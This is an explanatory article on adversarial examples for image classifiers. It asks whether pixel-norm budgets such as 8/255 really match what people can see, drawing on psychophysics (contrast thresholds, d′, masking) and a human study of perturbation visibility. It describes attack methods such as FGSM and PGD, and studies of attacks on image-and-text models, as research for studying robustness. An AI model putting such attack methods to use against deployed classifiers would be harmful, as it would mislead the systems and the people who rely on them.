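# Imperceptible perturbations and human perception: what robustness claims about images certify

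## What does an imperceptible-perturbation threat model claim about people?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "panda", "ostrich" or "stop sign". Neural networks do this very well on ordinary photographs, but someone with access to a network's internals can usually find a tiny change to a photograph that makes the network return a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly, and altered each one until the network labelled it "ostrich". The average alteration was 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel, which is under two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image.

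An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Whether the correct answer has changed depends on people, since what a picture shows is what people see in it. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that the change was imperceptible and that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". Most later work on robustness makes the same assumptions, usually through a single number that limits how much the pixels may change. Vision science and experiments on people can test how well that number stands in for human judgement, but researchers first have to specify which judgement they mean.

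### Threat models, norms and budgets

No classifier can keep the same answer under every possible change to its input. If an attacker may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier will correctly answer "dog". A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states the changes an attacker may make to an input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term more broadly, for assumptions about the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or a particular one), knowledge (full access to the model, or only its answers) and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The assumptions about capabilities are the ones that involve human perception.

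For images, researchers nearly always state the capability as a distance. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ for the list of differences between them, one entry per pixel value. A norm turns that list into one number. The general formula raises the size of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the widely used versions. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, given by the formula with p = 2. L∞ is the largest change to any single entry, which is the formula's limit as p goes to infinity. L0 is, by convention, the number of entries that changed.

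Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and suppose an attacker turns them into 108, 146, 200 and 51. The differences are 8, −4, 0 and 1, so

- L0 = 3, because three pixels changed;
- L2 = √(64 + 16 + 0 + 1) = √81 = 9;
- L∞ = 8.

Papers often divide pixel values by 255 first, which makes the L2 distance about 0.035 and the L∞ distance 8/255, or about 0.031. If the attacker had instead brightened all four pixels by 8, L∞ would still be 8, but L2 would rise to 16 and L0 to 4. Changing only one pixel by 9 would give the same L2 as the original change, but a lower L0 and a higher L∞. The three norms therefore rank the same changes differently, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which ranking matches what people see.

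The set of all images within a fixed distance of an image x is a norm ball, and its radius, written ε, is the budget. Under L∞ with ε = 8/255, every colour value may change by up to 8 steps at the same time. A colour thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so changing all of them by the full 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. L0 distances are not always comparable across papers. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels changed, while other authors count the channels separately, which can triple the figure.

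### Where the definition depends on a person

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the standard definition as three conditions. For a classifier F, an image x of class c, a distance D and a threshold ε, the image x′ is an adversarial example if

F(x) = c, and F(x′) ≠ c, and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The model labels x correctly and gives x′ a different label, and the two images are close. People gave x its label c, but nobody has labelled x′. Calling the model's answer on x′ a mistake assumes that c is still the right label, and of these conditions, only the closeness of the images gives a reason to think so. Carlini and colleagues openly assume that small changes under the chosen distance do not change the true class, so they use the distance in place of a human label for x′.

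Methods that use the bound make the same substitution. In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an inner search that looks in the allowed set around each training image for the change that raises the model's error most, and an outer procedure that adjusts the model to lower its error on that changed image, always scored against the original label. They write that they choose the allowed set so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images", use an L∞ ball, and leave richer notions of similarity to future research. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already observed, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that adversarial training resembles asking for labels on new images, except that a rule that copies the label of a nearby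 image replaces the person who would have answered.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, judged against the same copied labels. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of thumbnails in ten categories, and more than 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A certificate goes further and proves that the model's answer is constant throughout the ball. The proof covers only the model, so it is still an assumption that this answer is correct throughout the ball.

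### Three claims in one word

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what a real attacker would need, and its categories show that "imperceptible" covers at least three different claims about what a person would report.

One claim, about visibility, is that a person shown x and x′ together can't tell that they differ. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change indistinguishable, and they point out that whether people notice a change depends on how long they may look and whether they have any motive to search for differences.

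Whether the label is preserved is a different question, which depends on what x′ shows. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or put a wide border around it. Viewers will notice the change but tolerate it as long as they can still watch the fight.

Another test is for suspicion: the observer sees x′ alone, has never seen x, and has to say whether anything looks wrong. Gilmer and colleagues imagine people on a banned list who must pass both a face-recognition camera and human guards who don't know their faces. They can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, however little it resembles their own.

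Visibility is the most demanding of these. If an observer cannot tell x′ from x under given viewing conditions, then under those conditions the observer must also put both in the same category and find both equally ordinary. The reverse does not follow, since a sticker on a stop sign is visible but leaves it a stop sign, and an unaltered photograph of a different animal arouses no suspicion. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) draw part of this distinction. They separate a perceptual threat model, which contains only changes that people cannot see, from an unrestricted one, which contains any image that people and the classifier label differently. Their perceptual model assumes a true perceptual distance and a threshold below which two images look identical, and they note that the threshold may differ from image to image.

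Authors move easily between the claims, sometimes within one paper. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They argue for small budgets on the grounds that a sensible classifier should ignore differences finer than its input can store. This is a good argument and needs no human observer, but it doesn't support a budget of 8/255, which is eight storable steps. On MNIST they used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white, which is plainly visible. They justify this budget by saying that people can read the digits without difficulty, so their claim has moved from visibility to label preservation.

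More recent texts do the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, describes a perturbation so small that a human cannot observe it, adds that humans still recognise the original class, and later allows for a trigger object that is "imperceptible or innocuous". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes two pictures that seem identical to the human eye, then in the next sentence describes a very small value of ‖x − x′‖, linking the two only with the phrase "mathematically speaking".

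Experimenters sometimes measure whether people suspect that an image was altered, but report the result as imperceptibility. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) at least states the claims separately. For attacks that no pixel norm limits, it requires that people's most common label stay the same, and that their average rating of how modified the altered images look stay within a set tolerance of their rating for originals. It calls the second requirement imperceptibility, although people see each image on its own. In tests with 346 participants, all six attacks failed the second requirement.

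*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that handle both images and text, asked people to sort 50 single images, half of them attacked, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8. These figures help indicate whether an attack would go unnoticed by a person who has no original for comparison. The same people might have done far better with the two versions side by side.

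### Necessary, sufficient, and the price of failing

Suppose the claim is label preservation. The bound D(x, x′) ≤ ε is sufficient for this claim if every image inside the ball keeps the category of x. It is necessary if the ball contains every image that keeps the category, or at least every such image an attacker might plausibly use. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone, because a ball of radius zero is sufficient for any claim and a ball containing all possible images is necessary for any claim. A useful specification has to nearly satisfy both conditions.

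When the bound is not necessary for a change to go unnoticed, the threat model misses some attacks. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel, which a person would barely notice but which is a large change under any of the norms for most images. Sharif and colleagues measured the changes in two slightly shifted and rotated thumbnails. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 of the full range, more than 27 times a budget of 8/255. A model could have perfect robust accuracy inside the ball and still fail on such images, and defences built for norm-bounded attacks did fail on them.

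If the bound is not sufficient, the ball contains images that people would put in another category, and a model that gives the same answer throughout the ball misclassifies them. Adversarial training would then teach the model to label those images differently from people, which Sharif and colleagues compare to poisoning it. Their user studies, which asked people to categorise images within commonly used budgets, suggest that this is a real danger.

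Changing the radius may not help, because both failures can occur around one image. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip with several alterations of equal L∞ size, one of which is safe and another of which destroys the content. A ball big enough to include the safe alteration also includes the destructive one, so any classifier that is stable across the ball must still label the destroyed image "rose hip". A smaller ball excludes the safe alteration, so the model's behaviour on it isn't examined.

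Who is harmed when sufficiency fails depends on which claim is at stake. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) is concerned with visibility, in a setting where a human inspector screens images before the classifier receives them. If the ball contains visible changes, the attacker loses, because the inspector catches an attack that counts as small under the norm. A defender whose model ignores a visible but harmless speckle has lost nothing. A robustness score therefore depends on whether the ball is sufficient for label preservation. Evidence that people can see a perturbation at 8/255 does not by itself count against the score, though it does count against calling the perturbation imperceptible.

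Sen and colleagues also state the conditions under which a pixel norm would capture visibility exactly. One value of p must work for all images, and each image must have a threshold below which a typical observer sees no difference and above which the observer always does. Their experiment on human observers led them to reject this for every p. Benchmarks require an even stronger assumption, because they apply the same ε to every image.

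### Why researchers chose pixel norms

The literature offers little defence of measuring perturbations by pixel norms. Sen and colleagues found that 27 of 32 attack papers, each of the 27 with over 100 citations, used these norms. Of the 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had found similar uniformity among defences, with well over fifty recent papers assuming an attacker who is given a random starting image and can make only a norm-bounded change to it. They also searched for a real product or service whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change, and could not find a compelling one.

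Some papers openly acknowledge that they substitute a norm for human perception. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) explains that imperceptibility to humans is hard to measure and that the norm is a common approximation. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) instead defines the imperceptibility condition as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, so the claim that these perturbations are imperceptible is true by definition and carries no information about people. Recent work still uses norms but describes their role more clearly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the norm and radius an explicit part of the robustness specification and grants that neither of the norms it discusses models perception perfectly. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls the norms'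 use widespread and their relation to human perception "not straightforward".

Carlini and colleagues give a better reason than custom for using a norm bound, which is that it is precise, so different groups can test the same claim. Robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think a failure inside the ball almost certainly implies a failure outside it. This is a sensible case for treating the ball as a minimum requirement, but it depends entirely on sufficiency, because a changed answer inside the ball is a weakness only if the picture has kept its category. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attack within 8/255 on a picture of a house, after which both the model and most of the people who looked at the picture answered "road".

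## How do vision scientists measure whether a small change is visible?

Psychophysics is the part of vision science that measures how a physical change in a picture affects what people report seeing. Its methods are best suited to testing visibility, but each threshold they produce applies to one kind of pattern on one kind of background, seen on a given screen from a given distance. Pixel changes of 8 steps, the limit under a budget of 8/255, can therefore be glaring or nearly undetectable depending on how an attacker arranges them.

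### Forced choice and the just-noticeable difference

A detection experiment usually shows the participant two brief displays in a row. One contains a faint pattern, such as a patch of grey stripes, and the other contains only the background. The participant has to say which display had the pattern, guessing if necessary. This procedure, called two-interval forced choice, is convenient because someone who sees nothing will score about 50%.

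The experimenter repeats the test at many pattern strengths and plots the share of correct answers against strength. The resulting curve is the psychometric function, which Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, describe as the probability of detection at each contrast. Contrast compares the lightest and darkest parts of a pattern. If L is luminance, the amount of light the screen sends towards the eye, then

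contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min),

which is 0 for a blank field and 1, or 100%, for stripes whose dark bars emit no light.

Researchers often fit the curve with a formula like this one:

P(c) = 1 − ½ · exp(−(c/α)^β)

Here c is the contrast, α sets where the curve rises and β sets how steeply. With β = 3, an observer scores 56% at half of α, 82% at α and 98% at one and a half times α. Because the score rises gradually, experimenters define the just-noticeable difference, or detection threshold, as the contrast at which the observer reaches a score chosen beforehand. ModelFest, a shared dataset for testing models of vision, used 84% correct. A laboratory that used 75% would report a threshold about 15% lower from the same answers.

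A change below threshold can still be visible. When a change is just below an 84% threshold, an observer still picks the right display about four times in five. Human observers don't have the sharp threshold that Sen and colleagues' conditions require, so a specification has to state what detection rate is acceptable.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Studies of adversarial examples often use a simpler task, in which a person sees one image and says whether someone has altered it. The answers depend on both the person's eyesight and how willing they are to say "altered", so a participant who says it every time will identify every altered image, even if they can't see any of the changes.

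Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of rates. The hit rate H is the share of altered images that the observer calls altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clean images that the observer calls altered. The theory assumes that every image produces an inner impression of having been altered, that this impression varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and that altered images shift the curve upwards. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the size of the shift in standard deviations:

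d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An observer who flags 84% of altered images and 31% of clean ones has a d′ of 0.99 − (−0.50) = 1.49. A more cautious observer who flags only 50% of altered images but just 7% of clean ones has a d′ of 0 − (−1.48) = 1.48. The two can tell altered from clean about equally well, although their hit rates are 34 points apart. A third observer who flags 84% of both kinds has a d′ of zero.

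In the study of attacks on image-and-text models, people flagged 42% of the images attacked at 16 steps. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether they could detect the attacks, because we also need to know how often they flagged clean images. If they had flagged 10% of the clean images, d′ would be about 1.1, a respectable level of detection. If they had flagged 42% of the clean images, d′ would be zero, meaning they could not tell attacked images from clean ones.

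Forced-choice tasks mostly avoid the bias caused by a habit of saying yes, because the observer has to pick one of two displays. If the observer has no preference for the first or second display, the expected proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 76% correct, and ModelFest's 84% corresponds to a d′ of 1.4, so researchers can compare yes/no and forced-choice results on one scale.

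### Which patterns the eye picks up

Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold contrast, so an observer who needs a contrast of 1% to see a pattern has a sensitivity of 100. Sensitivity depends heavily on how fine the pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, where a cycle is one light and one dark stripe and a degree is a visual angle, about half the width of a thumb at arm's length. *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle* (2024) uses "window of visibility" to mean the range of patterns a person can see, and lists luminance, size, duration and distance from the point of gaze among the factors that change that range.

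*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete summary of the measurements. It fits one formula to nearly 2,300 data points from 18 studies. The formula's inputs are the pattern's fineness, flicker rate, colour and size, the light level, and the distance from the point of gaze. Its typical error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 in contrast, which is similar to the spread between people. Because laboratories use different procedures, the fit can multiply all the thresholds from a given study by a constant. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing the visibility of fine and coarse stripes than for predicting the exact threshold for either.

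Sensitivity to grey patterns peaks at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree and drops for coarser and finer patterns. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics…?*, attribute the drop for coarse patterns to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells dampen one another's responses. This reduces the influence of gradual changes in illumination, such as the shading across a wall. Sensitivity to fine grey patterns drops because the eye's lens blurs them before they reach the retina. Pixel norms don't account for how coarse or fine a pattern is. If an attacker shuffles the entries of δ, turning broad bars into speckle, its L0, L2 and L∞ norms don't change.

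People also detect a larger patch of stripes more easily, up to a critical area that shrinks as the stripes get finer. With Ashraf and colleagues' published parameters, a patch at 3 cycles per degree on a mid-grey screen has a contrast threshold of about 0.6% if its radius is one degree and about 2.1% if its radius is a quarter of a degree, even though the two patches have the same L∞ norm at equal contrast.

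Visibility also depends on colour. The visual system combines the signals of its three kinds of cone cell into a light–dark channel, a red–green one and a yellow–violet one, and patterns in different channels interact only weakly, according to *What is visible across the visual field?*. The colour channels respond well to coarse patterns, without the drop in sensitivity that lateral inhibition causes for coarse grey ones, but they resolve much less fine detail. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate of about 12 cycles per degree for the finest pattern that the red–green channel can resolve by itself, while people can detect grey stripes at 30. They also warn that the units of colour contrast are arbitrary across colour directions, so a higher sensitivity in one direction does not necessarily mean that people see that colour better.

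A digital pixel stores red, green and blue values, which are not the eye's channels. In sRGB, the usual encoding for photographs, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of a neutral grey, red 21% and blue 7%. A fine pattern that changes only the blue values therefore has the same norm as one that changes only the green values by the same number of steps, but about a tenth of the luminance contrast, and at pixel scale the eye relies mostly on luminance.

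### What texture hides, and what it reveals

All the thresholds so far were measured on plain backgrounds, but Hammou and colleagues point out that distortions in natural images rarely appear on such backgrounds. John Foley's 1994 experiments measured how a pattern that is already present, called the masker, changes the threshold for detecting another pattern added to it. HDR-VDP is a program that predicts which image differences people will notice, and its *Metric fitting results* recreate a version of Foley's experiments in which the observer looks for a small patch of stripes on a masker of the same frequency. Once the masker was clearly visible, raising its contrast raised the contrast that the patch needed. A masker so faint that people could barely see it made the patch easier to detect. Vision scientists call this the dipper effect, after the dip in the graph of threshold against masker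 contrast.

Both effects can come from one mechanism. Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, fitted Foley's data with a model in which a cell's response to contrast at first accelerates, while the pooled activity of other cells divides it down. A stripped-down version, with constants chosen only for illustration, is

R(c) = c^2.4 / (1 + c²),

where c is contrast in multiples of the threshold on a blank field. On a blank field, a contrast of 1 raises the response R from 0 to 0.5, so let 0.5 be the smallest rise that the observer notices. If a masker of contrast 0.5 is already there, the response is on the steep part of its curve and an added contrast of 0.73 is enough. With a masker of contrast 10, the division has flattened the curve, and the observer needs an added contrast of about 5.6.

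The dipper effect requires the light and dark stripes of the two patterns to line up. When the masker is random noise, the dip disappears but the masking at high contrast remains. Most natural texture is probably closer to random noise. Masking is also less selective than researchers once assumed. Foley and colleagues (2007) summarise the later view that masking comes from inhibition, and that a wider range of patterns can inhibit the detecting cells than can excite them. In this view, a masker that extends beyond the target can also change the result considerably. Gravel can therefore hide an added pattern that doesn't closely resemble it.

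In a threat model, then, the visibility of a change depends on the original image x as well as the difference δ. The same δ may be easy to see in a clear sky and invisible in foliage. Facilitation is a smaller effect, but it can make a faint ripple added by an attacker visible when the ripple lines up with a weak regular pattern in the image, even if neither would be visible alone.

### Contrast above the threshold

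A threshold is the point at which people begin to notice a pattern. Georgeson and Sullivan showed in 1975 that when two patterns differ in fineness, one at ten times its threshold does not necessarily look ten times as strong as the other at its threshold. Their observers viewed a reference grating (a field of regular stripes) at 5 cycles per degree and adjusted the contrast of a second grating, at anything from 0.25 to 25 cycles per degree, until the two seemed equally strong. They repeated this at eight reference contrasts, from 0.5% to about 63%.

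At low contrast the matches followed the sensitivity curve, so very coarse and very fine gratings needed more physical contrast to look equal to the reference. At high contrast, gratings of equal physical contrast looked about equally strong whatever their frequency, an effect called contrast constancy. Cai and colleagues explain that this is useful in daily life because walking towards an object lowers the spatial frequency of everything on it, and without constancy its apparent contrast would change with each step.

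No single weighting of frequencies therefore works for all budgets. Dividing each component of a perturbation by its detection threshold makes sense for predicting whether anyone will notice the perturbation, but it would understate how strong the fine detail looks in one that everyone notices. Robustness benchmarks use budgets of both kinds, from a fraction of a percent of the pixel range to a quarter of it or more.

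### The contrast of 8/255

To compare a budget with these thresholds, we have to convert pixel values into light. Screens don't emit light in proportion to the stored number. For all but the darkest values, the sRGB standard gives the luminance of a grey level v, as a share of the screen's maximum, as

L = ((v/255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

Mid-grey, level 128, has 21.6% of the maximum luminance. A grating that varies by 8 levels either way runs from level 120, at 18.78%, to level 136, at 24.62%. Its contrast is (24.62 − 18.78) / (24.62 + 18.78), or about 13.5%. A grating that varies by one level either way runs from 21.22% to 21.95%, and its contrast is about 1.7%.

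The comparison uses the viewing conditions that Hammou and colleagues assume for an ordinary desktop display, with a maximum luminance of 100 candelas per square metre and 60 pixels per degree of visual angle. The thresholds below are calculated with Ashraf and colleagues' formula and parameters for a still, grey patch with a radius of one degree, viewed at the point of gaze. The formula was fitted to measurements and predicts the threshold for an average observer. A real person's threshold could easily be 50% higher or a third lower.

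| Width of each stripe | Cycles per degree | Threshold contrast | ±1 level (1.7%) | ±8 levels (13.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 3 | 0.6% | 2.8 × threshold | 22 × threshold |
| 4 pixels | 7.5 | 1.1% | 1.5 × threshold | 12 × threshold |
| 2 pixels | 15 | 3.8% | 0.4 × threshold | 3.5 × threshold |
| 1 pixel | 30 | 21% | 0.08 × threshold | 0.6 × threshold |

Every entry in the last column has an L∞ size of 8/255. As broad stripes on a plain grey field, the perturbation is 22 times as strong as it needs to be for detection, and nobody with ordinary eyesight would miss it. It falls a little short of the average threshold when the stripes are one pixel wide. However, a screen draws such stripes as hard-edged bars, whose main sine-wave component is about 1.27 times as strong as the calculation assumes. Correcting for this raises the perturbation to about 0.8 times the average threshold,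 so someone with better than average eyesight might well see the stripes.

In the column for one level, a change of a single step is nearly three times the threshold when it forms broad stripes. Rounding errors in 8-bit images are often larger than human thresholds, so Cai and colleagues modified the vision models to accept finer values when preparing their test images. For the same reason, ModelFest required displays with grey steps smaller than a quarter of the threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for the tiny budget of their panda example may still be right about classifiers, but it doesn't show that people fail to see differences of that size.

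Unlike pixel-fine stripes, noise that moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random contains components of every frequency, including coarse ones. Averaging over a square of 10 by 10 pixels, which is half a cycle wide at 3 cycles per degree, divides the typical fluctuation by 10 and leaves about 0.8 of a level, or a contrast of 1.3%. That is still about twice the threshold for a coarse grating. The comparison is rough because random blotches are not a regular grating, but it suggests that people would see random noise at 8/255 on a plain background, mainly because of its coarse components. Adversarial perturbations are neither gratings nor pure noise, and how visible one is depends on its mix of frequencies.

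Contrast also depends on the grey level. The same change of 8 levels either way gives a contrast of about 24% around dark grey (level 64) and about 8% around light grey (level 224). Sensitivity falls in dim light, roughly with the square root of the light level, which counteracts the higher contrast in very dark areas. In a photograph, texture also masks the change.

### Why viewing conditions belong in the claim

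An image file doesn't set the image's size in degrees, so the table's second column holds only at 60 pixels per degree, which a viewer can change by leaning forward or zooming in. Enlarging the image twofold brings the one-pixel stripes to 15 cycles per degree and moves the ±8 grating from slightly below the threshold to 3.5 times above it. Enlarging it fourfold makes even the ±1 grating detectable. At twice the original viewing distance, the stripes are at 60 cycles per degree, and the formula gives a threshold above 100%. No contrast would then be enough to make the stripes visible, though this result extrapolates beyond the data behind the formula.

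An image in CIFAR-10, the most popular benchmark, is 32 pixels wide and covers about half a degree at 60 pixels per degree, or about a quarter of a thumb's width at arm's length. Few people could comfortably judge an image that small, so anyone who runs an experiment or prints a figure is likely to enlarge it. Tenfold enlargement moves a one-pixel pattern from the bottom row of the table to the top. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about whether the same perturbation is visible, without any dishonesty, because the images were displayed at different sizes.

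The screen and the room change the contrast that reaches the eye. If reflected room light adds 10 candelas per square metre to every part of the example display, the contrast of the ±8 grating drops from 13.5% to about 9%. This makes no practical difference to the visibility of the broad stripes but puts the finest ones further below the threshold of visibility. Ashraf and colleagues list other influences, including glare from a surround of different brightness, the observer's age, errors of focus at short distances and the use of one eye or two. Sensitivity with two equally good eyes is about 1.4 times as high as with one.

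Viewing time matters mainly because people see fine detail only near the point where they are looking. According to the formula, a pattern at 3 cycles per degree needs roughly four to six times as much contrast to be visible ten degrees away from that point, depending on the direction, and sensitivity falls more steeply for finer patterns. A viewer with half a second gets one or two glances, while someone with a minute can inspect the whole image. The formula takes flicker rate as an input but not viewing time, so its thresholds can't determine what a patient viewer would find. How the experimenter presents the two images also matters. If they are side by side, the observer has to remember one while looking at the other. If they alternate in the same place, the difference between them flickers, which removes much of the eye's insensitivity to coarse patterns.

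Vision scientists routinely record the viewing conditions. ModelFest's protocol specifies a mean luminance of 30 candelas per square metre, 120 pixels per degree, viewing with both eyes and natural pupils, and patterns that fade in and out over half a second. Its dataset contains four thresholds from each of 16 observers for each of 43 patterns. HDR-VDP's *About the data set* covers a situation closer to adversarial examples, in which noise, compression artefacts, blur and gratings were added to small regions of photographs. Participants saw four images side by side and had to pick one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The entry for a grating on a patch of rock lists the pattern, the mean luminance of the image, the luminance of the surround, the viewing distance of 0.9 metres, the type of screen and the resolution of 60 pixels per degree.

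## Do equal pixel distances look equally different?

The thresholds for gratings suggest that two perturbations with the same pixel distance can differ greatly in visibility. Sen and colleagues tested this on photographs. Sharif and colleagues had asked people to categorise altered thumbnails, but people can notice changes to a normal-sized photograph that are much smaller than those that would make them categorise it differently. Sen and colleagues therefore let each participant find the point at which a change became visible, then measured its size.

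### One test for every norm

They tested what they call the central hypothesis, that a single p suits every photograph and that each photograph x₀ has a sharp threshold r(x₀). Under this hypothesis, an "ideal observer" with the population's median eyesight notices that an altered version x differs from x₀ exactly when ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≥ r(x₀).

If equal Lp distances look equally different, all versions of a photograph that look just noticeably different from it are at the same Lp distance from it. To test this for p = 2, a researcher can alter a photograph in two ways, increase each change separately until an observer just notices it, and compare the two L2 distances. This checks only one value of p at a time.

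To test every value at once, Sen and colleagues used perturbations of a special form. They chose s of the photograph's colour values and moved each of them by the same number of steps, a. Values below 128 went up and the others went down, so none could leave the range from 0 to 255. The general formula for a norm then reduces to

‖x − x₀‖ₚ = (s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p).

Two perturbations that alter the same number of values share the factor s^(1/p), so they should become noticeable at the same a. If people need a larger a to notice one than the other, then no pixel norm correctly predicts what they notice, whatever the values of p and r(x₀).

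### Three photographs and ten kinds of change

The photographs show a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each is 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 colour values. Sen and colleagues altered each photograph in ten ways, eight of which have the special form. The other two come from standard attacks on the image classifier Inception V3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of that kind.

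The table gives the median size, in steps out of 255, at which participants first noticed each change. It covers the photographs used in the main comparisons. The macaw and attack figures follow from the distances the study reports.

| Change | Values altered | Median size when just noticeable |
|---|---|---|
| Red value of the centre pixel | 1 | about half the answers were "give up" |
| Red value of one random pixel | 1 | about half the answers were "give up" |
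| Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 (panda), 62 (cat) |
| All colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 (panda) |
| Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 (cat) |
| All colours in a block of 8 by 12 pixels | 288 | 35 (cat) |
| All colours in a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 (panda), 12 (cat) |
| All colours in the whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 (panda), 8.5 (macaw) |
| FGSM attack | up to 268,203 | 4 (panda) |
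| PGD attack | up to 268,203 | typically 2 (macaw) |

Each trial began with the unaltered photograph. The right arrow key made the change one step stronger, and the left arrow key made it weaker. Participants submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original. They did not know what kind of change to expect or how large it currently was. They had to remember the original, although they could return to it with the left arrow key. In the eight specially built conditions, anyone who still saw no difference at 128 steps could give up.

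Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Besides the 30 real trials, each person completed four guard trials, in which an unfamiliar picture stayed the same for 19 key presses and turned very noisy at the 20th. The analysis kept only the 42 people who stopped between the 18th and 22nd press in all four, a range that allowed for keys repeating when held down. This removed people who were clicking through without looking and people who stopped well before the picture changed. The experiment had no other check for such false alarms.

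### What people noticed

On the panda, the median L1 distance at which people noticed a change was 1,068,581 for the FGSM attack and 8,928 for the 96 scattered pixels. The first figure is about 120 times the second, and they would be equal if people judged by L1 distance. L∞ fails in the opposite direction, since people noticed the attack at about 4 steps but the scattered pixels only at 31. The norms in between do better, with the attack's distance about 3.9 times that of the scattered pixels under L2 and about 1.3 times under L3. L0 also fails because it counts altered values and so stays the same as *a* rises from 1 to 128, yet people noticed most of these changes only once *a* was large enough.

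The other tests of L2 and L∞ gave similar results. On the macaw, the median L2 distance was 1,049 for the PGD attack and 4,402 for the change to the whole picture. On the cat, people needed 35 steps to notice a change to the small block and 12 to notice a change to the large square, which is consistent with larger patches being easier to detect.

These comparisons rule out particular norms, but another tests all pixel norms at once by changing the same number of values in different places. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat image, either scattered at random or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37. If both changes were equally visible, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. Sen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people look at eyes. The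 altered pixels around the eyes are also closer together, which may itself make the change easier to notice, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either one counts against every pixel norm, because no pixel norm takes account of where the altered pixels are.

Visibility also depends on which colours change. On the panda, changing 288 scattered red values became noticeable at 57.5 steps, while changing all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels became noticeable at 31. This fits red's small share of a grey pixel's luminance.

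A third result is that people noticed a change to the central square of the panda photograph at 6 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Under any norm with a finite p above zero, altering more values by the same amount gives a larger distance, so people should have needed fewer steps to notice the whole-picture change. Sen and colleagues suspect that the black-and-white animal makes the edge of the square stand out. People noticed the FGSM attack at 4 steps, although it also alters nearly every value. The whole-picture change moves values towards mid-grey, so it mostly lowers the photograph's contrast, whereas the attack adds speckle.

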